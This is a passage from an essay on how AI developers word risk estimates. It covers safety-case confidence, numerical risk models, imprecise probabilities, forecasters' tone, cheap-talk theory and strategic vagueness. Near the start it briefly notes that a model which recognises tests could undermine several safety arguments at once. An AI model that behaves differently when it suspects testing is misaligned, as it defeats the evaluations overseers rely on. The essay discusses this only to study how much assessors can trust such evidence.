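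Small doubts also add up within an argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a fragment of a safety case arguing that a model lacks the ability to create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The fragment has seven components, all of which must hold. If they are independent, 95% confidence in each gives only about 70% confidence in the whole, and reaching 95% in the whole requires about 99.3% in each (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). Even if they aren't independent, 99.3% confidence in each still gives at least 95.1% in the whole, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to at most 4.9%.

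A full safety case has many more than seven components. Barrett and colleagues expected developers to find such high confidence very hard to reach, especially for claims about future events. They also found it difficult to put numbers on confidence, though they thought trying to do so could improve a safety case.

Several separate arguments for the same claim can together support more confidence than any one of them alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four arguments that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice is "very unlikely". They draw on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the specific training the assessed models went through, and the company's assessment of their alignment. Each supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them to reach "very unlikely" is reasonable if they would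 fail for different reasons. However, a model that recognises tests could undermine more than one of them, and Anthropic lists unnoticed test awareness among the assessment's limitations. Readers could check how much the company had allowed for this overlap if the report gave numbers instead of likelihood words.

### SaferAI's case for numbers

Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, think that assessors should estimate the harm itself. Murray and colleagues there published a six-step method, which they have mostly tried on cyberattacks. They first choose concrete scenarios, each with a kind of attacker, a target and a method of attack. They then split the risk in each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance that an attempt gets through every stage, and the damage if it does. They estimate these factors first for attackers who use little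 or no AI.

Next they pick measurable indicators, such as benchmark scores, and ask experts how much a model with a given score would change each factor. The experts give a most likely value and a range. Language models can stand in for some of the experts after their answers are checked against human ones. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws values at random from distributions fitted to those ranges and calculates the damage each time. From the resulting spread of outcomes, an assessor can estimate, for example, a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in extra damage a year.

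Murray and colleagues give several reasons for preferring numbers. A regulator can compare a numerical risk estimate with other risks and set a limit, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does when it requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. People who disagree about an estimate can find which factor they disagree on. Numerical forecasts are also easier to prove wrong. Someone who predicts that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime losses can defend that prediction after almost any outcome, but a forecast of a tenfold rise would be hard to defend if losses stayed flat.

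The method depends on data that often doesn't exist. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence yet on harm caused by AI, which makes their models hard to validate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) used the method to translate companies' thresholds into expected harm, calculated as attempts × chance of success × harm per success. For cyberattacks, it started from an estimate that global losses are about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and filled in much of the rest with its own illustrative values. For biological weapons, it found the public evidence too thin to support a number.

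The simulation is also limited to the doubts that the experts stated. If they all overlook the same scenario, or misjudge what a benchmark score implies, the resulting range will be too narrow. An assessor would still have to add the chance that the model itself is wrong, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg recommend.

### Whether a single probability must leave something out

Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief, could object that numbers don't have to leave anything out. The formula for a flawed argument, for example, incorporates doubts about the argument into a single probability. On this view, a developer that puts a risk at 1% and then adds that it is unsure of its reasoning hasn't finished the calculation, and it should publish 3% if its doubt makes that a better estimate.

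A common criticism of single-number estimates is that they don't show how far new evidence would move them. Suppose two developers each put the chance that a model will fail in a certain kind of task at 1%, but one estimate carries the weight of ten trials and the other the weight of a thousand. Each developer then runs one more trial and sees a failure. By the standard Bayesian rule for updating a rate, the first estimate rises to 10% ((0.1 + 1) ÷ 11) and the second to about 1.1% ((10 + 1) ÷ 1,001). A regulator would want to know how much weight an estimate carries, because further testing before release is worth much more when the weight is low.

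*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes measuring "belief" and "plausibility" separately. In its example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. They know that at least one side has a star, so their belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the plausibility is 4/6. The gap between the two comes from ignorance about the unseen sides. Asked for a probability, the person might reasonably say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides they have seen, but this leaves out both the belief and the plausibility.

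The same thing can happen with estimates of AI risk. In a study that Lohn discusses, a group worried about AI put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 25%. He shows that this figure could mean 25% certainty that the catastrophe will happen and 75% certainty that it won't, or 0.1% certainty that it will, 0.3% certainty that it won't, and ignorance about the remaining 99.6%. The ratio of evidence for and against is one to three in both cases. Lohn therefore suggests that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it.

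A Bayesian has a good answer to at least the example of the two developers. Each should have a distribution over possible failure rates, and the one with less evidence should have a wider distribution. That information is lost only when they publish just the average. This seems right, and it makes the dispute less important for risk documents. Even if probabilities can express all of a developer's doubts, developers mostly publish test rates, which don't. The numbers in most current documents therefore leave out uncertainty because of what companies choose to publish. If a company released full distributions, with an allowance for errors in its own reasoning, its wording would add much less.

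### Ranges and imprecise probabilities

A developer could also publish a range, such as "between 0.01% and 2%". In the SaferAI method, a range summarises a distribution, so some values within it are more likely than others. Philosophers and statisticians who favour imprecise probabilities instead represent a person's belief by a set of probabilities compatible with the evidence, and don't treat any of them as better than the rest. They update every probability in the set on new evidence, and the set usually narrows as the evidence builds up. On this reading, the width of the range shows how much the author doesn't know.

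Imprecise probabilities make decisions harder. Suppose a company would release a model if the chance of a certain disaster were below 1%. If its estimate is a range from 0.01% to 2%, it can't tell whether the risk is below that limit. It could act on the upper end, but then it might withhold a model only because it knows too little about the risk. Some people would consider that sensible and others far too cautious.

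The philosopher Adam Elga raises a more basic problem in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). In his example, someone is offered two bets on the same event, one right after the other, and can take either or both. One bet costs $10 if the event happens and pays $15 if it doesn't. The other pays $15 if the event happens and costs $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But someone whose probability for the event runs from 10% to 80% seems free to refuse each bet in turn, since each loses money on average at one end of the range. Elga concludes that rational people should have precise probabilities. His argument is a serious objection to imprecise probabilities as a theory of rational belief. It is a weaker objection to publishing ranges, because a company can report how little it knows and still use some other rule to make decisions.

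An author who gives a range still has to choose a number for each end, and one who can't defend an estimate of 1% may find 0.01% and 2% no easier to defend. A phrase like "very low but not negligible" lets the author avoid choosing them, but readers then have to guess what range the author means.

### Catastrophes with no precedent

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, doubt that anyone can give useful probabilities for the worst outcomes. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to estimate one. Insurers count past accidents, but there is no set of similar cases for human extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third way is personal judgment, and they argue that governments shouldn't base policy on judgments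 that forecasters can't justify.

Forecasters also can't easily prove their skill. A good record on elections or wars may not carry over to unprecedented disasters, and testing very small probabilities takes a great many cases. If a type of disaster had a 1% chance of occurring in each of 300 separate cases, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even 300 cases without a disaster would therefore only begin to show whether a forecast of 1% or 0.01% was more accurate. The wide spread of existing estimates is consistent with this difficulty. In the study that Lohn discusses, the concerned group's probability was 250 times the sceptical group's 0.1%.

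The argument is about extinction, but much of what developers assess is more ordinary. Cybercrime, for instance, has a long record of losses, which provides a baseline for estimating how much a model adds to them. The argument applies better to biological catastrophe and loss of control over AI, where there are few or no past cases to count.

If nobody can tell whether a risk is 0.01% or 1%, a developer that calls it "very low" is guessing just as much as one that publishes a number. The phrase avoids false precision, but a reader can learn from it at most what the developer believes and how firmly. That is useful only where the developer knows more than the reader. Developers do know more about their own tests, including how the model behaved when it suspected it was being tested. They probably have much less of an advantage in judging how an unprecedented catastrophe would unfold.

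## Evidence that forecasters' tone predicts errors in their numbers

The argument's third premise is that authors' uncertainty affects how they write. Economists have tested something close to this on forecasters, who issue a number together with a written commentary and later find out what happened. In several studies, the commentary's wording helps predict how far off the number will be, which means the commentary adds information to the number. The average effect is usually small, and it comes more from how optimistic the wording is than from how vague it is.

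### The Federal Reserve's Greenbook

Before each meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, the central bank's staff write a forecast of the economy. Until 2010 this forecast was called the Greenbook, and it contained single figures for growth, unemployment and inflation over the coming quarters, with several thousand words of explanation. The staff worked on both for about two weeks and usually finished the text a day or two after fixing the numbers. The public could read it only five years later.

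Sharpe, Sinha and Hollrah (2019), in *The Power of Narrative Sentiment in Economic Forecasts*, scored the tone of the Greenbooks from January 1970 to December 2009. They took a general dictionary of positive and negative words and removed those that mean something different in economics, which left 231 positive words, such as "buoyant", and 102 negative ones, such as "sluggish". For each document they subtracted the count of negative words from the count of positive ones, giving extra weight to words that had been rare in the previous 40 Greenbooks. They rescaled the scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A score of −1 therefore means that a text was clearly gloomier than usual, not that negative words outnumbered positive ones, which seldom happened.

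The method ignores context, so it counts "rise" as positive even in "no further rise". To check whether this mattered, Sharpe and colleagues rescored the text without words that followed a negation, and the new scores had a 98% correlation with the old ones. A bigger problem is that scores fluctuate from one document to the next, probably in part because the drafters change and because much of the text describes revisions since the last forecast. Sharpe and colleagues therefore also calculated a smoothed version, the trend in tone.

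### How the test works

The forecast error is the actual figure minus the forecast, so a negative error for growth means that the economy did worse than the staff expected. Sharpe and colleagues fitted a straight line to the errors:

error = a + b × tone

If the numbers already reflect everything in the text, b should be zero. Here are six invented forecasts, all of 3% growth:

| Tone | Actual growth | Error (percentage points) |
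|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.0% | −3.0 |
| −1 | 3.5% | +0.5 |
| 0 | 1.5% | −1.5 |
| 0 | 3.5% | +0.5 |
| +1 | 3.0% | 0.0 |
| +1 | 3.5% | +0.5 |

The best-fitting line is error = −0.5 + 0.75 × tone. If a gloomy text (−1) accompanies a growth forecast of 3%, the expected error is −1.25 points, which implies growth of 1.75%. Tone accounts for about 21% of the variation in these errors (R² ≈ 0.21).

In this example, a gloomier text signals a worse bad outcome but no change in the good one, which the average doesn't show. The worse outcome falls by 1.5 points each time the tone drops by one, while the better outcome is the same at every level of tone. Economists look for such patterns in real data with quantile regression, which fits separate lines to the low and high ends of the outcomes.

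### Growth and unemployment

In the real Greenbooks, a more favourable tone went with higher growth and lower unemployment than the staff had forecast, at every horizon from one quarter to four. The effect was small on average, with tone explaining 3% of the variation in growth errors one quarter ahead and 4% four quarters ahead. The trend in tone explained more, accounting for 12% of the variation in growth errors and 14% in unemployment errors at four quarters. Adjusting the four-quarter growth forecasts for this trend would still have made the typical error only about 6% smaller (√0.88 ≈ 0.94).

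Tone was much more useful in bad times. Sharpe and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in actual growth over four quarters a forecast explained, both alone and together with the trend in tone. They did this for the staff's forecasts and for the Blue Chip consensus, an average of forecasts mostly by economists at private firms.

| Forecasts | Number alone | Number and trend in tone |
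|---|---|---|
| Staff, when economic uncertainty was high | 20% | 58% |
| Staff, predicting growth of 2.5% or more | 31% | 44% |
| Staff, predicting growth below 2.5% | About 0% | 31% |
| Blue Chip, predicting growth of 2.5% or more | 21% | 31% |
| Blue Chip, predicting growth below 2.5% | 1% | 33% |

When the staff expected a weak year, their exact figure barely helped predict how weak it would be, but their text still did. The Greenbook's tone also predicted the errors of the Blue Chip economists, who hadn't seen the Greenbook, so its predictive value wasn't limited to correcting a quirk in the staff's own numbers.

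Tone also predicted share prices. A rise of one unit in the trend in tone, or about 1.5 standard deviations, went with returns 9% higher over the next 12 months. The link was so strong in periods of weak forecasts that Sharpe and colleagues called the results "almost embarrassingly" dramatic. Findings that strong are a reason for some caution. The sample has several hundred documents but only seven recessions, and successive forecasts of the next four quarters mostly cover the same months, so the documents provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. The growth and unemployment results also come from fitting a line to past data, which is easier than predicting new data.

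### Mostly a warning of bad outcomes

The quantile regressions for growth resembled the invented example. At the tenth percentile of errors, where growth fell furthest short of the forecast, the effect of tone was about twice the average effect, and the trend explained up to 17% of the variation. At the ninetieth percentile, tone explained nothing. For unemployment, the trend explained 26% of the variation at the high end, where unemployment most exceeded the forecast, and tone explained nothing at the low end.

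For inflation, by contrast, tone did not predict whether the outcome would be above or below the forecast, but gloomier texts preceded larger errors in both directions. This result is the closest to the premise about uncertainty because it connects wording to the size of the error rather than its direction.

Some of the lopsidedness in the growth results reflects observable conditions. When Sharpe and colleagues controlled for an index of economic uncertainty, or one of financial conditions, tone still predicted growth errors, but about equally at both ends. They also tried to confirm that tone tracks the risks forecasters perceive. In another survey, private economists give probabilities for a range of outcomes, which show whether they think a bad surprise is more likely than a good one. Tone was unrelated to this measure. The test is indirect, because the economists surveyed did not write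 the Greenbook, but the result leaves unclear what exactly the staff were expressing.

### Policymakers' words and staff words

The committee members who receive the staff's forecast also make their own, and transcripts record what they say about it. In *The FOMC versus the Staff*, Filippou, Mitchell and Nguyen (2023) compared 77 of these transcripts with the matching staff documents from 1979 to 2017. Their simplest measure was how often the word "risk" appeared, as a share of all the words in each text. They then tested whether this share helped to predict the economy after accounting for both sets of numerical forecasts.

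Adding the two counts of "risk" raised the share of variation explained from 68% to 76% for unemployment and from 36% to 43% for growth, but left it at 87% for inflation. When policymakers talked more about risk, unemployment tended to be higher and growth lower than one would expect from the numbers. Filippou and colleagues found the words most useful for explaining unusually good or bad outcomes, especially for growth and unemployment.

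The detailed results are less consistent. More talk of risk by the staff was associated with lower unemployment, the opposite of the result for policymakers. Filippou and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between the two counts, which rise and fall together. That is plausible, but it means that neither count is easy to interpret by itself. For growth, the estimated effect of policymakers' words was larger at the top end of outcomes than at the bottom, which doesn't match the Greenbook pattern. A clear link to inflation appeared only when Filippou and colleagues chose from a much longer list of word measures, which makes a chance match more likely.

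### The Bank of England

The Bank of England's Inflation Report is a better comparison for AI developers' documents in one respect, because the Bank publishes it immediately. Clements and Reade (2020), in *Forecasting and forecast narratives*, studied the reports from 1997 to 2018. They scored words as positive or negative, doubled the score after a word like "really", halved it after one like "slightly", and reversed it after "not". The method still makes mistakes, such as counting "elevated" as good news in a sentence saying that unemployment "remains elevated".

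Tone forecast growth and inflation less accurately than the Bank's numbers did, but it predicted errors in the Bank's growth forecasts for the current quarter and the next one. Clements and Reade warn that they tested eight horizons, so some results could look significant by luck. If each test had a 5% chance of a false positive and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be about one in three. The current-quarter effect is about four standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be luck. The next-quarter effect is only about two standard errors from zero, so it could more easily be luck.

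Tone did not predict errors in the inflation forecasts at any horizon, and changes in tone did not predict how the Bank later revised its numbers. In one version of the test, more favourable wording went with lower growth than forecast seven quarters ahead.

Jones, Sinclair and Stekler (2018), in *A Textual Analysis of the Bank of England Growth Forecasts*, studied the same reports, with particular attention to the 2008 recession. The Bank did not forecast the recession, but they found that the Bank had noticed an underlying weakness in the economy beforehand and conveyed this more clearly in the text than in the figures. This fits the idea that forecasters' tone predicts errors in their numbers, but it is a single episode, and people who know that a recession followed can easily find warnings of it.

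Readers may also have already taken the information in public wording into account. In a preliminary paper, *The Predictive Power of Fedspeak*, Hallmark and Sokol (2026) tried to improve a forecasting model with headlines about the Federal Reserve. Between October 2020 and April 2025, adding either of two simple tone scores made unemployment forecasts no better, or up to 17% worse. A language model's richer summary of the headlines reduced the errors by 19% to 43%, but professional forecasters were still more accurate. Hallmark and Sokol infer that the professionals were already using the headlines' information about unemployment.

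### Financial analysts

Analysts at banks and brokers write company reports that combine pages of text with a few summary figures (an earnings forecast, a target price, and a recommendation to buy, hold or sell). They have an interest in staying on good terms with the companies they cover, so their position is more like that of AI developers' staff than the Greenbook forecasters' position was.

Huang, Zang and Zheng (2014) examined 363,952 reports in *Evidence on the Information Content of Text in Analyst Reports*. The text gave investors information beyond the summary figures and predicted companies' earnings growth over the next five years. Investors reacted more strongly to negative text than to positive text. In an earlier version of the paper, which Huang presented at Xiamen University's *127th Seminar on Finance and Accounting*, investors gave negative opinions twice as much weight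 as positive ones. This makes sense if analysts are reluctant to criticize, because their criticism is then more credible than routine praise. Text also mattered more when investors had less reason to trust the figures in the report.

Other studies also find that analysts' text adds information to their numbers. Asquith, Mikhail and Au, in *Information Content of Equity Analyst Reports*, rated how strong analysts' written justifications were. Once they included these ratings, changes in the earnings forecasts and recommendations explained less of the market's reaction, and in some of their models these changes were no longer significant. Caylor, Cecchini and Winchel (2017), in *Analysts' qualitative statements and the profitability of favorable investment recommendations*, found that analysts' written reasons helped to predict which favourable recommendations would make money, even after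 allowing for the summary figures. A regulator comparing several models that developers all call "low risk" is in a similar position, because only the developers' reasoning can distinguish them.

Tone alone can mislead, however. *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?* (2025) found that the text of analysts' reports predicted returns mainly when the tone was negative but the analysts expected good long-term prospects. Investors seem to have overreacted to the bad news in these reports, and anyone who only counted negative words would have made the same mistake.

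Chen, Montone and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Forecasts*, report the most worrying result for readers of developers' documents. They measured the tone of company managers in earnings calls, where managers present results and then take analysts' questions. Analysts revised their forecasts in line with the managers' tone, and those revisions led to systematic errors. The revisions were more strongly associated with tone in the prepared presentation, which managers control more, than with tone in the question-and-answer session. Managers know a great deal about their companies, as developers do about their models, but their tone was still an unreliable guide for analysts.

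### Why tone might carry information

Forecasters who express something in their text that their numbers leave out could change the numbers. There are several possible reasons why they don't.

One explanation is that the numbers describe the most likely case. Economists commonly believe this of the Greenbook, according to Filippou and colleagues. Suppose the staff see an 80% chance of 3% growth and a 20% chance of a recession in which output falls by 2%. Average growth is then 2% (0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2). If the chance of recession drops to 5%, the average rises to 2.75%, but the most likely outcome is 3% in both cases. If the staff publish 3% both times, only the text can reflect the higher chance of recession. The example also produces the lopsided pattern in the Greenbook results. The tenth percentile of growth is −2% when the chance of recession is 20% and 3% when it is 5%, while the ninetieth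 percentile is 3% either way.

This explanation fits the evidence best, and it clearly applies to AI risk too. The most likely result of releasing a model is that no catastrophe follows, so a forecast of only the most likely case would leave out nearly everything that matters. But the recessions in these studies were fairly common, and the results concern the worst tenth or fifth of outcomes. They are not evidence that wording tracks a change in risk from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000.

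Another possible reason is that forecasters are reluctant to revise. A forecaster who thinks growth will be a full point lower may cut the forecast by half a point now and half a point next time, to avoid seeming erratic, while the text reflects the whole change at once. If so, the latest revision should predict the next error, and controlling for that revision should make tone much less predictive. When Sharpe and colleagues did this, the effect of tone on growth errors did not change. Controlling for recent share prices, another sign of news that the staff might have been slow to use, weakened the average effect somewhat but not the effect on bad outcomes. The Bank of England result is also evidence against this explanation, because tone did not predict forecast revisions there, as it should have if the numbers were slower to change than the text.

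Forecasters may also know things that don't fit their models. Clements and Reade suggest that forecasters might hint at an approaching change in the structure of the economy but consider it too speculative to put into a figure. They add that forecasters may be more candid in prose than in numbers. The analyst studies offer some support for the idea that forecasters' text contains knowledge from outside their models. Huang and colleagues found that text was more useful when it concentrated on nonfinancial topics, and that it became less informative after Regulation FD, an American rule of 2000 that stopped companies from giving selected analysts private information. Some of what investors had learned from the text therefore seems to have come from analysts' conversations with managers.

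This third explanation probably applies best to AI developers, at least when they describe their own models, because their staff have access to far more private information than any analyst had.

### Optimism and vagueness

Most of these studies measured optimism, so "growth will certainly be sluggish" and "growth might conceivably be sluggish" get the same tone score, although the second is far more hedged. The evidence is therefore more relevant to a change from "very low" to "low", which is a change in outlook, than to the addition of a hedge such as "we believe".

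The few results on words for uncertainty are mixed. Sharpe and colleagues counted "uncertain" and "uncertainty" in the Greenbooks. Many of the documents contained neither word, and the words were rare even in the run-up to the 2008 financial crisis, when tone was among the gloomiest in the whole sample. The count was only weakly correlated with tone.

Filippou and colleagues also used a broader list of words for risk and uncertainty. When they combined it with their other measures, unemployment tended to be lower than the forecasts implied when the staff used more of these words. A reader who took each expression of doubt as a warning would therefore have been wrong on average. The staff's count rose after June 2010, partly because the document had gained a section on risk and uncertainty. A new heading in a developer's template could similarly raise the count in its system cards.

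Counts of weak modal verbs, such as "may" and "could", come mostly from research on company annual reports. Filippou and colleagues discarded all words of fewer than four letters before counting, which removed "may". Among the analyst studies, Huang and colleagues came closest to testing hedges. They found that text was more useful to investors when analysts wrote it more assertively, meaning that hedged text moved prices less. Investors would have reacted this way if they took a hedge to mean weaker support, so the finding is compatible with hedges being informative about confidence. It is equally compatible with hedges being padding.

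Tone scores depend heavily on the choice of word list. When Sharpe and colleagues rescored the Greenbooks with a well-known list designed for company accounts, the results had only a 16% correlation with the scores from their own list. Neither list would suit a document about weapons and cyberattacks, where "threat" and "danger" appear however safe the model is.

### Long records and private readers

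Economists could test what the Greenbook's tone predicted because they had 40 years of forecasts and knew how each had turned out. The Bank of England now publishes a statistical review of its own past accuracy, the *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). Developers' risk reports have no comparable record. Sharpe and colleagues weighted each document's words by their use in the previous 40 documents, and a company that wrote two reports a year would need 20 years to produce that many. With no catastrophes to compare the wording with, researchers could use smaller outcomes, for example by testing whether more worried wording in system cards preceded more incidents after release, though developers also decide which incidents to describe.

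The staff who wrote the Greenbook were also writing for colleagues who needed an accurate picture, and they knew that outsiders would wait five years to read it. When Sharpe and colleagues scored the committee's public documents in the same way, the tone of the detailed meeting minutes had a correlation of 0.51 with the Greenbook's tone. For the short statements issued straight after meetings, the correlation was 0.04, even though the committee had just read the Greenbook's forecast. Brevity may explain much of the difference, since a few sentences leave little to count, but the statements were also the texts that markets would react to within minutes.

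## How vague wording can conceal what an author knows

The Greenbook's authors had little reason to reassure anyone, but a company that sells access to an AI model would like customers and regulators to think the model is safe. The argument's fourth premise is that the doubts of authors with such an interest still show in their wording. Theory and experiments suggest that their wording conveys some of this information, though much less than a disinterested author's would, and that readers need to take the interest into account to recover it.

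### A sender who wants to reassure

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) introduced the standard model of this problem. A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and sends a message. The receiver then makes a decision that affects both of them. The sender faces no direct penalty for any message, true or false, and the receiver can't check whether it is true. Economists call this "cheap talk".

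Suppose a developer knows where its model's risk lies on an index from 0 to 1, and a regulator considers every value equally likely. The regulator wants an accurate estimate. The developer wants that estimate to be 0.1 below the truth, which would mean lighter rules, but no lower, because a serious accident would hurt the developer too. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the regulator's estimate and the one that side wants.

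The regulator can't rely on exact reports here. If it believed them, a developer with a risk of 0.5 would report 0.4. If the regulator learned to add 0.1 back, the developer would report 0.3, and so on. Coarse messages can be reliable because the developer can then understate the risk only by a large amount, which it may not want to do.

Suppose there are two messages, "low" for any risk below a cut-off *t* and "high" for any risk above it. The regulator's best estimate is the middle of each range, *t*/2 or (1 + *t*)/2. A developer whose risk is exactly *t* wants an estimate of *t* − 0.1, and for the cut-off to hold it must have no preference between the messages. So *t* − 0.1 has to be halfway between the two estimates:

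t − 0.1 = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2] = t/2 + 0.25

This gives *t* = 0.7. "Low" therefore covers every risk up to 0.7. A regulator estimates the risk at 0.35 after reading "low" and at 0.85 after reading "high". A developer with a risk of 0.75 wants an estimate of 0.65, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so it reports "high" voluntarily.

Three messages are impossible. The same reasoning makes each range narrower than the one below it by four times the gap in interests, or 0.4 in this case. Three ranges that add up to 1 would need widths of about 0.73, 0.33 and −0.07. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give general formulas for a sender who wants a higher estimate. Reversed for one who wants a lower estimate, they produce these figures:

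| How far below the truth the developer wants the estimate | Most messages it can credibly use | Risks covered by the most reassuring message |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0 to 0.26 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0 to 0.49 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0 to 0.65 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0 to 0.70 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0 to 0.74 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 |

Most of the detail disappears at the reassuring end of the scale. Even when a developer's interests are almost the same as the regulator's, its most reassuring message covers a quarter of all possible risks.

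In the two-message case, the regulator's typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.29 before it reads a message. Reading "high" reduces the error to 0.09, but reading "low", which happens 70% of the time, reduces it only to 0.20. "Low" rules out the worst 30% of risks but leaves the regulator only a little better informed.

A regulator who understands the developer's interest isn't misled on average, because 0.35 is the average of the risks that developers call "low". Someone who assumed that "low" meant the bottom third of the scale would estimate about 0.17, roughly half the true average. Dean (2017) points out in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, that the sender could use the names of football teams as messages, because a message's meaning comes entirely from when senders use it.

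The developer also loses from this arrangement. Its average loss is about 0.041 with two messages, compared with 0.01 if the regulator always knew the truth. A developer would therefore benefit from committing to accurate reports in advance, such as through an outside audit, even though it would be tempted to slant each report once it knew the result.

The theory may underestimate how much senders reveal. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people revealed less as interests diverged, as the theory predicts, but often revealed more than it predicts. When the researchers gave the sender's role to eight language models, the models mostly stated the true value plus their bias, so a reader who knew the bias could subtract it. But the models would not have gained anything by being vague, so the experiment is weak evidence about companies that would.

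The model may also be too optimistic. It always has another equilibrium in which the sender's messages mean nothing and the receiver ignores them. In the model, the receiver also knows exactly how large the sender's bias is, but outsiders can only guess at an AI developer's bias.

### Vagueness as a substitute for lying

Developers can't lie as freely as the senders in a cheap-talk model, because California's SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which senders can withhold information but not lie. Vague wording appeals to such senders because it can be true and still mislead.

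In *Hiding an inconvenient truth*, Serra Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2011) tested this with a two-player game about contributing to a shared project. Only the leader knew whether the project's value was low, intermediate or high. At the intermediate value, both players gained if both contributed, but each could gain more by letting the other contribute alone. A leader who wanted the follower to contribute therefore had a reason to hide an intermediate value.

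When leaders had to state a precise value, they frequently lied by exaggerating it. When they could be vague, they were vague about intermediate values. The 2010 working paper by Serra Garcia and colleagues adds that they were not vague about high ones. A follower who noticed this pattern could have worked out from the vagueness alone that the value was intermediate, but the followers apparently didn't notice and kept contributing.

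*Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) looked more closely at readers. The experiment divided 158 people in Munich into senders and receivers, who played 15 rounds with changing partners. In each round, the sender saw a quality score from 0 to 5, each equally likely. Receivers earned more for guessing the score accurately, and senders earned more when the guess was high. In one version of the game, senders could disclose any range that contained the true score, or say nothing. In the other, they could disclose only the exact score or say nothing.

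In the experiment by Deversi and colleagues, senders who could use ranges typically gave one that ran from the true score up to 5. A sender with a 2 would say "between 2 and 5", much as a college ranked tenth calls itself a "top 10" college. A sophisticated receiver should guess 2, because a sender with a 3 would have said "between 3 and 5". A naive receiver takes the middle of the range and guesses 3.5. Deversi and colleagues classed 57% of receivers as sophisticated and the rest as naive. On average, receivers guessed a quarter of the way up the range, while the true score was 13% of the way up.

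Receivers' guesses improved with practice, falling from 32% of the way up the range in the first five rounds to 19% in the last five, though they were still too high. But receivers saw the true score after every round, and readers of AI developers' documents almost never get such feedback. Words are also harder to read sceptically than ranges. If a developer puts a risk "between 0 and 2%", a sceptic can assume 2%, but "low" has no stated upper limit.

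Banning ranges had mixed effects. Senders disclosed something in only 51.5% of rounds, compared with 75% when they could be vague, and those with low scores mostly said nothing. Naive receivers' average errors still fell by about a quarter of a point. Sophisticated receivers did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among all receivers, the ban significantly reduced errors only when Deversi and colleagues left out the 30% of cases in which senders had not followed their best strategy. They argue that professionals would make fewer such mistakes, which is plausible for a company with lawyers and a communications team.

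These results support requiring developers that choose to describe a risk to give numbers or narrow ranges. The rule would work better if developers also had to describe the risk, because some would probably say nothing otherwise.

Authors may also use vague words to persuade themselves. *Motivated reasoning and verbal vs. numerical probability assessment* (Piercey, 2009) examined this in accounting, where people often have a conclusion they would like to reach. Earlier research had found that people assess probabilities in much the same way in words and in numbers. Piercey predicted that the two would diverge when people wanted a particular answer, and an experiment supported this. People could "word-smith" several features of a phrase at once to justify the conclusion they preferred. An employee who hopes that a model will be safe enough to release could likewise settle on "fairly unlikely"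 without intending to deceive anyone. The phrase would match the employee's belief, but that belief would be too optimistic.

### What companies do in their filings

Company reports are the best large source of evidence on interested authors, because researchers can compare what managers wrote with how the company later performed. Li (2008), in *Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence*, measured how hard annual reports were to read by their length and their Fog index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs:

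Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

A text with 20-word sentences and 20% long words scores 16, about the level of a university graduate. If both figures rise to 25, it scores 20. The University of Michigan's *Firms with hard-to-read annual reports have lower earnings* draws on a sample of more than 55,000 annual reports. Companies with lower earnings wrote longer and less readable reports, and a company's report became harder to read after its earnings fell. Among profitable companies, those with more readable reports had longer-lasting profits.

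Li suggested that managers might be hiding bad news, but losses may just take more explaining than profits. *The Fog Index in Accounting Research*, a review, notes that researchers have struggled to separate complex language from other kinds of complexity. In *Primacy of Numbers*, Siano and Wysocki found that readability scores were closely related to how many numbers a text contained, and that this count largely accounted for earlier results about readability. Checking where AI developers give figures in their documents and where they don't may therefore be more useful than measuring sentence length.

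Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, tried to separate the two explanations using earnings calls. Analysts on these calls discuss the same business as the managers but have no reason to obscure it. The researchers therefore treated the part of managers' complexity that the analysts' language could account for as informative, and the rest as obfuscation. Informative complexity was associated with smaller gaps in knowledge between investors, and obfuscation with larger ones. Arnold (2018), in a summary of the study also titled *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, reports that obfuscation reduced liquidity, the ease of trading a company's shares, by as much as 12%.

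The same approach could work for AI risk. If outside reviewers who have seen the same evidence hedge as heavily as the developer does, the hedges probably reflect the difficulty of the subject. If the reviewers write plainly where the developer is vague, the developer's interests more likely explain the vagueness. This comparison requires reviewers who have access to the evidence and are free to publish in their own words.

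Investors seem to recognize evasive language eventually. IR Impact's *IR papers* (2023) describes an analysis of more than 60,000 earnings calls, in which managers often responded to disappointing results with hopeful statements that contained no figures. The more managers did this, the more negatively investors reacted, though the reaction built gradually.

### Legal caution and boilerplate

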